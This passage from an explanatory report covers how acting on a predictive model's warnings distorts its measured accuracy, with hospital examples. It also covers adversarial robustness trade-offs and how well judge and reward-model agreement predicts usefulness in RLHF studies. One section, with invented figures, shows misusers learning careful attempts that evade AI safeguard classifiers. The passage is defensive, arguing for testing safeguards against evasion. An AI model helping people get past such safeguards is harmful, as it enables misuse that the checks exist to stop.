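van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC indicates benefit or harm. The answer depends on whom the hospital treated before it had the model:

| New policy | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
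| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The 1,000-patient example belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups and that nothing else about them changes. Hospitals usually treat some patients before adopting a model, so the table is more a warning against reading AUROC on its own than a practical test. In simulations with plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

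They also prove a result about calibration, which means that predicted risks match how often events occur. If a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once staff act on it, then either staff have not changed whom they treat or the changes did not affect outcomes. In the 1,000-patient example, the monitor has helped someone only if the event rate among flagged patients falls below the predicted 60%.

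### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a formal treatment in 2020 under the name performative prediction. An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed distribution of cases. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model f, because people act on its predictions. If D(f) is the distribution that results from using f, then:

performative risk of f = average error of f on cases from D(f)

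*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) analyses a special case in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the characteristics the model uses to predict it. Hospital warnings are close to this case.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point, where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes of acting on them. A stable model matches its own records, but it isn't necessarily the most useful one.

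To see why, take the 100 flagged patients again, but suppose doctors treat a share of them equal to the predicted risk. A prediction of 60% leads them to treat 60 patients. Treatment still prevents three quarters of events, so:

event rate = 60% × (1 − 0.75 × predicted risk)

| Predicted risk | Patients treated | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct without treatment) | 60 | 33 |
| 33% (after one retraining) | 33 | 45 |
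| 45% (after two) | 45 | 40 |
| 41% (where retraining settles) | 41 | 41 |
| 100% | 100 | 15 |

The first prediction is right about untreated patients, but the records show an event rate of 33%. If a developer retrains the model to predict 33%, doctors treat fewer patients and 12 more have the event. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 41%, where it matches the records exactly but eight more patients have the event than under the original model. A prediction of 100% would be badly wrong but would prevent the most events. The example doesn't justify exaggerated warnings, because it ignores side effects and doctors would soon stop believing the model.

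Minimising performative risk doesn't solve this either. With squared error, the best prediction in the example is about 43%, and 40 patients still have the event. Calibration can also conflict with minimising performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes, even within many subgroups, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

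Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation of retraining by Vaid and colleagues (2023), based on 130,000 critical care admissions. According to HealthDay, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining, with recall held at 90%. A new model for predicting death also lost 8 to 15 percent if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model's success distorts the data used to train the new model.

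Retraining can also make a harmful policy permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and the model estimates a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get the machine, more of them die, and the retrained model estimates their chance at zero.

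### What happened in real hospitals

Real deployments show that acting on warnings can reduce events among flagged patients. The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians in one group if the reading indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

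Among patients whose recordings the model rated high-risk, 0.2% died of heart problems when physicians received the warnings and 2.4% when they did not. Counting cardiac deaths among flagged patients as correct predictions would make the model's precision 12 times lower in the group where it helped. The size of this difference is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. The reduction in deaths from all causes among high-risk patients was smaller, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 and an interval of 0.53 to 0.90.

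A larger but non-randomised study also supports this. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) describes a system that checks hospital records every hour and alerts a team of nurses. The company's hospitals in Northern California introduced it in stages, so researchers could compare 15,487 cases in which staff received an alert with 28,462 in which the system would have sent one if it had been active. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a 16% reduction in deaths, less than the raw figures suggest.

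It is harder to tell whether a poor score in practice comes from a poor model or a good response to its warnings. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and a precision of 12%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment can produce low figures like these, but they do not show that it did so here, and a model that predicts badly would produce the same figures.

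The evidence that success lowers a monitor's measured accuracy comes mostly from mathematics and simulation, because few hospitals publish the figures needed to check it. In the review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, 66% of the studies of models in use did not report the models' accuracy in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two a marked decline. Outcome data are also scarce. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found only one randomised trial whose main result was lower mortality, the electrocardiogram trial.

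### When people adapt to a classifier

A classifier's decisions can also change its future inputs. Someone whose message a spam filter blocks may give up or reword it, and the same is true of safeguard classifiers, which screen the prompts and answers of AI systems. Suppose a safeguard catches 99% of crude attempts to misuse a system and 50% of careful ones:

| | Crude attempts | Careful attempts | Share caught | Number that get through |
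|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 | 100 | 94% | 59 |
| Most crude users give up | 90 | 100 | 73% | 51 |
| Half the crude users learn to be careful | 450 | 550 | 72% | 280 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the catch rate can fall whether successful misuse falls or rises. In the second row, the safeguard has deterred people, and less misuse succeeds than at launch. In the third row, people have learned to evade it, and nearly five times as much misuse succeeds as at launch. A fixed test set collected at launch would show a 94% catch rate in all three cases. Developers need to test a safeguard against people who are trying to get past it, and to estimate how many attempts succeed as well as what share it catches.

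Adversarial training is one way to prepare a classifier for such people. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then trains the classifier on the changed version. This can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the classifier learns to rely less on clues that are useful on average but easy to tamper with.

Suppose a classifier can use either one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time and can't be altered, or 100 weak ones. Each weak clue is a number that averages 0.3 in the right direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the average points the right way 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can push every weak clue by 0.6 in the wrong direction moves the average from 0.3 to −0.3.

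| Classifier relies on | Ordinary inputs | Attacker shifts clues by 0.1 | Attacker shifts clues by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak clues | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| One strong clue | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training against the stronger attacker favours the strong clue and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a trade-off exists in a simple setting. It also argued that robust classifiers learn features that differ from those of ordinary classifiers and fit human perception better.

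Later reviews largely agree that the trade-off is common. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that several studies found a significant trade-off and describes a comparison of 18 image classifiers by Su and colleagues. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) concludes that high accuracy and high robustness are rarely possible together.

But the trade-off depends on how much an attacker can change. Against the weaker attacker in the table, the classifier that uses the weak clues is better on both ordinary and altered inputs, so there is no trade-off. The larger reward models that Tamber and colleagues hardened against tampering also lost no average accuracy. A developer therefore shouldn't take lower accuracy as a sign of robustness, since a badly trained classifier has lower accuracy too.

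### How to measure a monitor that people act on

The most direct remedy is to withhold the monitor's warnings in a random sample of cases and record the outcomes. In the 1,000-patient example, withholding 10 of the 100 warnings would leave about six events among those 10 patients, which matches the true precision of 60%. But a sample of 10 has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and warnings could have prevented four or five of those events. Cutting the margin to 10 points would require withholding about 100 warnings, which would allow about 45 avoidable events.

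Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the warnings in normal care. It is easier to defend before a monitor has proved useful, or where a missed event does little harm, as with a spam filter.

A second option is to use patients whom staff left untreated for other reasons. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. Overall precision or AUROC among untreated patients is misleading, because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. But the event rate at each level of predicted risk can still be informative. If doctors base treatment only on the prediction, then among patients with a predicted risk of 60%, those left untreated should have the event as often as those treated would have without treatment.

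Doctors usually know more than the model, and they may leave a high-risk patient untreated because that person looks well. The untreated patients then have fewer events than the model predicts. Feng and colleagues show that this bias cancels out when the method looks for a change over time, provided the bias stays constant. Their method adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. They tested it on real records with a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and the alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic.

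The method works less well when doctors trust the monitor too much. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients. Few of those patients went untreated, so the alarm came much later than when doctors paid less attention to the model. If staff treat every flagged patient, as in the 1,000-patient example, there are no untreated flagged patients to learn from.

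Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an estimate of the prevented events back to the records:

- Precision = (15 recorded + 45 prevented) / 100 flagged patients = 60%
- Recall = (15 recorded + 45 prevented) / (55 recorded + 45 prevented) = 60%

The number of prevented events is the number of additional patients treated multiplied by the reduction in their risk, here 100 × 45 percentage points, or 45 events. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while uncorrected precision was off by about 65% and uncorrected recall by about 40%.

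The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the true reduction in risk is 45 points but researchers estimate 35, the corrected precision is 50% instead of 60%. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless or harmful. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh propose including treatment as an input to the prediction model. Ansari and colleagues similarly object that if treated patients are sicker, the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

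All these methods estimate how well the monitor predicts. To find out whether it helps, researchers can compare patient outcomes with and without it. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give randomly chosen groups of care-givers access to the model. Researchers then compare outcomes for all patients, flagged or not, between care-givers with access and those without. In the 1,000-patient example, they would see 55 events with the monitor and 100 without it, whatever its measured precision. Comparing outcomes before and after launch gives weaker evidence, because other changes in care or the season may explain the difference.

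Such trials can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end. A disappointing result also doesn't show what went wrong, because the model may predict badly, staff may ignore its warnings, or the treatment may not work. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often staff follow the model's advice. If staff usually follow it and the model's apparent accuracy falls, the model may be succeeding, and the hospital should check patients' outcomes before replacing it.

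## How often do agreement and usefulness disagree?

When researchers test several judges on both measures, the judge with higher agreement is usually more useful, but exceptions are common. In most of these studies, the judge with higher agreement was the less useful one in 16% to 40% of pairs. One study with only four judges found no such reversals on its main test, while another, which mixed reward models of different origins, found them in 55% of pairs. These figures vary too much, and come from too few judges, to support a general rate.

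### From a correlation to a rate

Studies usually report a correlation between agreement and usefulness, which does not directly show how often a developer would pick the worse judge. If the two measures are jointly normal across judges, with correlation r, a standard result gives the chance that two randomly chosen judges are in the wrong order:

chance of a reversal = ½ − arcsin(r)/π

If r is the correlation between agreement and usefulness, the share of pairs that agreement puts in the wrong order equals the angle whose cosine is r, divided by 180 degrees. With r = 0, the angle is 90 degrees and half the pairs are in the wrong order, so agreement is no better than a coin toss. With r = 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and a third of pairs are in the wrong order. Even with r = 0.87, which most people would call a strong correlation, the angle is about 30 degrees and one pair in six is in the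 wrong order.

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with several judges that explain their verdicts. Policy quality had a correlation of 0.366 with the judges' label accuracy and 0.947 with their fidelity scores. These correlations convert to reversal rates of 38% and 10%.

The formula assumes that the judges form one population, without clusters or outliers, and that usefulness rises linearly with agreement. It also assumes a random pair of judges, whereas developers usually choose between good ones. It counts every reversal, including tiny ones and those caused by measurement noise.

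Two other methods don't assume a normal distribution. If a study reports Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, ignoring ties. If it lists every judge's scores, anyone can count the pairs in the wrong order.

### The studies side by side

Three of the studies are from 2024 and are now out of date, because much stronger judges and policies have replaced the ones they tested. These are the experiment with human votes by Frick and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) and *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024). The newer ones are the study by Lai and colleagues, the RewardBench 2 experiments by Malik and colleagues, the robotics study *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and the study of personal preferences *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

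The two training methods in the table are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the reward model chose the pairs.

| Study | Judges | Agreement test | Measure of usefulness | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
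| Wen and colleagues (2024) | 10 | Gold judge's preferences on RewardBench | Gold score, best-of-N | 0.75 | 17% (from tau) |
| | 10 | Same | Gold score, PPO | 0.64 | 27% (from tau) |
| Frick and colleagues (2024) | 9 | Human preference pairs | Human votes, DPO | 0.77 | 22% (8 of 36) |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | 4 | Cleaned HH-RLHF pairs | Automatic reward score, PPO | 0.88 | 0% (0 of 6) |
| Malik and colleagues (2025) | 113 | RewardBench 2 | Benchmark scores, best-of-N | 0.87 | 16% (formula) |
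| | 17 | RewardBench 2 | Benchmark scores, PPO | 0.72 | 55% (75 of 136) |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Several versions of one model | Error on held-out robot episodes | Success at simulated tasks | 0.83 | 19% (formula) |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | 6 | Personalized RewardBench | LLM grades, best-of-N | 0.26 (Spearman) | 40% (6 of 15) |
| | 6 | Same | LLM grades, PPO | 0.37 (Spearman) | 33% (5 of 15) |
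| Lai and colleagues (2026) | Several | Preference labels | Benchmark scores | 0.37 | 38% (formula) |

The studies do not report the correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, which follow from the scores they list.

### Reward models that take turns as the gold judge

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of judge and gold judge. The researchers measured a judge's usefulness by dividing the gain in gold score from optimising for that judge by the gain from optimising for the gold judge itself. If optimising for the judge raises the gold score by 6 points and optimising for the gold judge raises it by 10, the judge's usefulness is 60%.

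The paper describes the relationship between accuracy and usefulness as weak, although it is about as strong as in most of the other studies. The relationship also depends on the training settings. Across PPO drift penalties from 0 to 0.10, tau ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, so between 23% and 31% of pairs were in the wrong order. Real reward models differ in more ways than the amount of noise in their labels, so reversals may be more common among them.

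Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimisation in an ideal case. Suppose a judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer with a high judge score then probably owes part of it to lucky noise. On average, only a share d of any rise in the judge's score is real:

d = variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise)

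The same noise determines the judge's accuracy on random pairs. Wen and colleagues solved their equation for accuracy numerically, but the arcsine rule gives an exact answer:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π

A judge with 75% accuracy has d = 0.5, so half of any gain in its score is real. The real share is about 10% at 60% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

In this ideal case the more accurate judge always has the higher d, so accuracy would be enough to predict overoptimisation. The measurements did not fully match this case. With one gold judge, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably under nearly every judge, even though some of the accuracies were similar. This suggests that the judges' errors favoured particular kinds of answer, as in the experiments with trigger words, rather than being only independent noise.

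### Nine policies rated by people

The experiment by Frick and colleagues is especially valuable because people, not another model, compared the policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the better one in a training pair, and the worse one came from a random position in the same ranking. The training was otherwise identical.

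In the data that Frick and colleagues list, accuracy and human ratings rank eight of the 36 pairs of reward models in opposite orders, which matches the formula's 22%. For four of the eight, the 95% intervals of the policies' ratings do not overlap. But in two of those four, the reward models differ by less than half a point in accuracy, so they are practically tied on agreement.

The remaining two reversals are harder to dismiss:

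| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Human rating of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |

OffsetBias was the least accurate of the three but produced the policy that people liked best. The lead of 24 to 27 points is modest, since on this scale it means winning about 53% or 54% of votes. These reversals are still among the best supported in the literature. The main doubt is that Frick and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model, so luck in training could explain part of the gap.

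### Two studies in which agreement worked well

Liu and colleagues (2024) began with HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better and kept only pairs on which at least three of its choices agreed. They also removed pairs with toxic preferred answers, empty answers or two identical answers. They used four reward models of about 7 billion parameters to train policies with PPO.

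| Reward model | Accuracy, mixed test set | Policy's score, mixed test set | Accuracy, helpfulness | Policy's score, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 25.4% | −8.6 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 70.0% | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 71.4% | −7.2 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 79.5% | −7.5 |

On the mixed test set and for harmlessness, the more accurate reward model always gave the better policy. For helpfulness, Pythia and Starling were in the reverse order. These results support using accuracy to rank judges, but four judges would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. Ranking them was also fairly easy because one was worse than random guessing. An automatic reward score measured the outcome, so the results do not show whether people would have preferred the same policies.

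Lee and colleagues measure a more reliable outcome, whether a robot completes its task. Their judges rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of its attempt. They measure agreement by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the correct one. In simulation, they compared versions of one judge from different stages of its training, along with the untrained model. Robot policies trained using the versions with smaller errors were generally more successful on three tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

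They then tested two different judges on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each task after training:

| Source of rewards | Average error on the benchmark | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A person | – | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

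The judge with the smaller error was much more useful on both tasks, neither of which had appeared in its training. Two judges are too few to estimate how often agreement and usefulness diverge, but the gaps are large.

The simulation result is also evidence against the accuracy paradox of Chen and colleagues, who likewise compared reward models from different stages of training but had a weaker measure of success. However, the wide gap in quality between an untrained judge and a fully trained one makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and such a correlation is less helpful for choosing between two finished judges.

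### The same reward models in two jobs

The RewardBench 2 experiments show how much the rate of disagreement can depend on what a reward model is used for. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models both for best-of-N selection and for training a policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N score | Score after PPO |
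|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own model family, suitable training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From the same family, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From another model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

RewardBench 2 put 23 of the 136 pairs of reward models (17%) in the wrong order for best-of-N, and 75 (55%) for PPO. The highest-scoring reward model gave the best results of all 17 in best-of-N, but PPO with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. This reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy started from Tulu. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to limit the gain from PPO.

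Most of the 75 reversals involve the five reward models in the last row. Of the 70 pairs that include at least one of them, 53 are reversed. Among those five, a higher score on RewardBench 2 always goes with a worse policy. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for reward models from the other starting model with a weaker penalty on drift, and the gap remained. Other accuracy benchmarks had the same problem.

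The other 22 reversals come from the nine reward models in the first row. Their policies differ by at most 1.2 points, so many of these reversals may be noise. They are harmless for a developer, because any of the nine would have produced a policy about as good.

The conversion formula also fails badly on the PPO results. A correlation of 0.72 should mean that about 25% of pairs are in the wrong order, but the true figure is more than twice that. The correlation is positive only because of three deliberately poor reward models, which score very low on both measures. Without them, it is about −0.72. A developer would never consider those three, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to choosing a reward model in practice.

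For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the leading reward model's training recipe on a model from the policy's own family, rather than download the leading model itself.

### Six judges of personal taste

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's known wishes and another that was good in general but neglected them. The researchers tested many judges on these pairs but used only six to select answers and train policies. All six were reward models that give a single score.

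Ma and colleagues present their benchmark as a faithful predictor of usefulness. It did predict better than two older tests of personal preference, whose Spearman correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but its own correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are low. With six judges, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The margin of error for each reward model's accuracy is about three points either way, but that precision does not make up for having only six judges.

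Most of the reversals come from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest average accuracy of the six, 54%, but came second in both best-of-N and PPO. Without it, only two of the remaining ten pairs are in the wrong order for best-of-N and one for PPO.

InternLM2-1.8B's success could be a real reversal. The test pairs came from a strong model, while the policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, was very small, so the reward models judged much weaker answers in use than in the test. The success could also reflect the preferences of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which graded the results.

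The PPO scores look unstable as well. The policy trained with one Skywork reward model rose from about 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from about 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. Training included no penalty on drift, which may have let some policies collapse.

### Close calls and top picks

A rate for random pairs is too pessimistic for judges that differ widely in agreement and too optimistic for close ones. Take a correlation of 0.77, as Frick and colleagues report. Accuracy among their nine reward models had a standard deviation of about three points. Under the same normal assumption, the chance of a reversal is:

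| Difference in accuracy | Chance that the less accurate judge is more useful |
|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 42% |
| 3 points | 20% |
| 6 points | 4% |

A leaderboard lead of less than a point is therefore weak evidence that one judge is more useful than another, but a lead of six points would usually be enough to decide between them if they are otherwise comparable.

Choosing the most accurate judge has worked better than you would expect from the pair counts. The most accurate reward model also produced the best policy in the studies by Frick and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, and on the mixed test set of Liu and colleagues. If accuracy were unrelated to policy quality, the most accurate model would produce the best policy in all three about once in 216 times.

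Wen and colleagues had less success. They averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. The clearest failure came in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, where the reward model with the highest score finished 15th of 17.

### Why there is no general rate

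Most of the studies have too few judges to give a precise estimate. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.77, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, which corresponds to between 43% and 10% of pairs in the wrong order. Only the best-of-N experiment with 113 reward models is precise, with an interval of roughly 14% to 20%. The results are also not fully independent, because Frick and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used InternLM2 and Skywork reward models.

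Reversals are also more common among judges with similar accuracy. Suppose the correlation between accuracy and usefulness is 0.87 across a broad mix of judges, and a developer considers only a group whose accuracy varies a third as much. If usefulness scatters around the trend as much as before, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.51, and the reversal rate doubles from 16% to 33%. Frick and colleagues picked nine popular models that did well on the original RewardBench, and among them, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings. Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes, possibly because the models trained on different amounts of data had such similar accuracies.

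Rates from other jobs vary just as much. Agreement and usefulness disagreed in 15 of 36 pairs of Xi and colleagues' critics, 13 of 62 pairs of AlpacaEval's judges, and no pairs of the five judges that Han and Kim used. Zhang and colleagues found seven reversals in eight comparisons, but that rate isn't comparable because they compared verdict formats, not a random sample of judges.

AI graders can raise or lower the measured rate of reversals. Random errors in their grades weaken the correlation between agreement and usefulness and create false reversals. If the grader shares the biases of the test labels, agreement appears to track usefulness more closely than it does. Of the studies in the table, only Frick and colleagues had people rate the policies, and only Lee and colleagues measured success at a physical task.

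Selective publication may also distort how often agreement and usefulness appear to disagree, though nobody knows in which direction. A finding that accuracy misleads is surprising, so researchers are more likely to write it up than a case in which the more accurate judge was also more useful. People who build a benchmark have the opposite incentive, because a high correlation with usefulness is a reason to adopt it.

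A larger study would help, but if the true correlation were 0.77, even 30 judges would leave an interval of about 15% to 31%, and the study would require training at least 30 policies. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost.

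## Which tests predict whether a judge will be useful?

The tests that best predict a judge's usefulness are usually those that most resemble its real job. They tend to cost more, so it makes sense to start with a cheap test and pay for a better one when the choice matters. The table gives rough costs for testing one judge on 500 prompts.

| Test | Scores needed from the judge | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
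| Fixed pairs | 1,000 | None if the labels exist |
| One right answer against nine wrong ones | 5,000 | Wrong answers from several models |
| Pairs from the policy | 1,000 | New answers and 500 new labels |
| Best-of-64 | 32,000 | 32,000 new answers and a way to grade the picks |
| Stress test | 1,000 for each kind of alteration | Writing the alterations or searching for them |
| Short training run | About 50,000 | The training itself and an independent panel's grades |
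| Trial with people | About 50,000 | The training itself and about 1,000 votes per comparison |

The last two rows assume 100 training steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt.

### Fixed pairs

A fixed-pair test measures how often a judge prefers the better of two stored answers. It takes minutes, anyone can repeat it, and it identifies very poor judges. Its main weakness is that a judge can often pick the better answer without assessing its quality.

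For example, a judge that favors short answers does well on the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench. A person wrote each right answer, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote each wrong one. The human solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments), and the wrong ones are usually longer. Kim, Kang and colleagues replaced the human solutions with step-by-step versions by GPT-4o, which average 407 tokens (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, 2025). One small reward model's score then dropped sharply, which suggests that it had relied on length.

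Fixed pairs predict a judge's usefulness better when the test also checks the judge's reasons. Lai and colleagues' fidelity score counts a verdict only if its explanation is sound. The score's correlation with policy quality was 0.92 to 0.96 on three sets of pairs. This method works only for judges that explain their verdicts, and it needs a stronger model to check the explanations.

Some benchmarks come with evidence that they predict usefulness, but the choice of statistic can make them look better than they are. Ma and colleagues report low Spearman correlations, 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, but NDCGs of 0.92 and 0.93. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Two older benchmarks reached an NDCG of 0.66 to 0.70 even though their rankings were almost unrelated to the results.

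### One good answer against many bad ones

In this design, the judge passes an item only if it scores the right answer above every wrong one. If a judge ranks the right answer higher in 90% of single comparisons and its errors are independent, it passes 73% of items with three wrong answers. A judge that is right in 80% of comparisons passes 51%, so a 10-point gap grows to 22 points. The design also reveals when a judge badly overrates one kind of wrong answer, which an average over pairs can hide.

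Kim and colleagues made the most detailed study of how to build such a test. They began with an expensive measure of how far each of 14 reward models leads a policy astray. The policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model picked its favourite from larger and larger groups. A gold judge or the answer key then scored the picks. The degree of overoptimisation, γ, compares the fitted curve for the gold judge, f, with the curve for the reward model, g:

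γ = area between f and g / area under f

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. If the area under f is 10 and the area between the curves is 2, γ is 0.2. Computing γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that predicts it. They tried 16 designs, including these:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | What counts | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
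| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench's design) | Right beats wrong | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | Right beats wrong | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by Qwen1.5-7B | Right beats wrong | 0.68 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Right beats wrong | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One wrong answer in three styles | Right beats all three | 0.21 |
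| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Right beats all three | 0.92 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All nine comparisons correct | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Share of nine comparisons correct | 0.89 |

An r² of 1 means a straight-line fit to the test score predicts γ perfectly, and 0 means the fit doesn't help predict γ. These figures are for one of two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, with the answer key as the standard. The pattern was similar for the other policy.

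Kim and colleagues draw three rules from the results:

1. Make the right and wrong answers as alike as possible in everything except correctness, including length and number of steps.
2. Compare several right and wrong answers to each problem, since a single pair is unreliable.
3. Take the answers from many different models. Restyling one answer adds little, as the row with an r² of 0.21 shows.

Tests that followed the rules were also generally better at predicting more practical outcomes, the results of best-of-64 sampling and PPO. In code, a test built this way predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, did. In safety, the test's Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's scores correlated strongly and negatively with them.

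Some of the tests' agreement with γ comes from the set-up, because both use the same 500 problems. γ is also calculated from best-of-N picks, so it is bound to track best-of-N results. Its correlation with PPO results (r² above 0.7) is better evidence that it measures something useful.

Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing the test that tracks γ most closely. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83. They compare this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

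A likely reason is that PPO and best-of-N use a judge's scores differently. Suppose judge A gets eight of nine comparisons right on every problem, while judge B gets all nine right on half the problems and five of nine on the rest. A strict score, which counts a problem only if all nine comparisons are right, gives A 0% and B 50%. But A gets 89% of all comparisons right, and B gets 78%. Best-of-N depends on the judge's top pick, so the strict score suits it. PPO learns from all the answers, and Kim and colleagues found that the strict score predicted its results less well.

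The warning is plausible but is based on few judges. The PPO experiments used at most ten reward models. With ten models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93.

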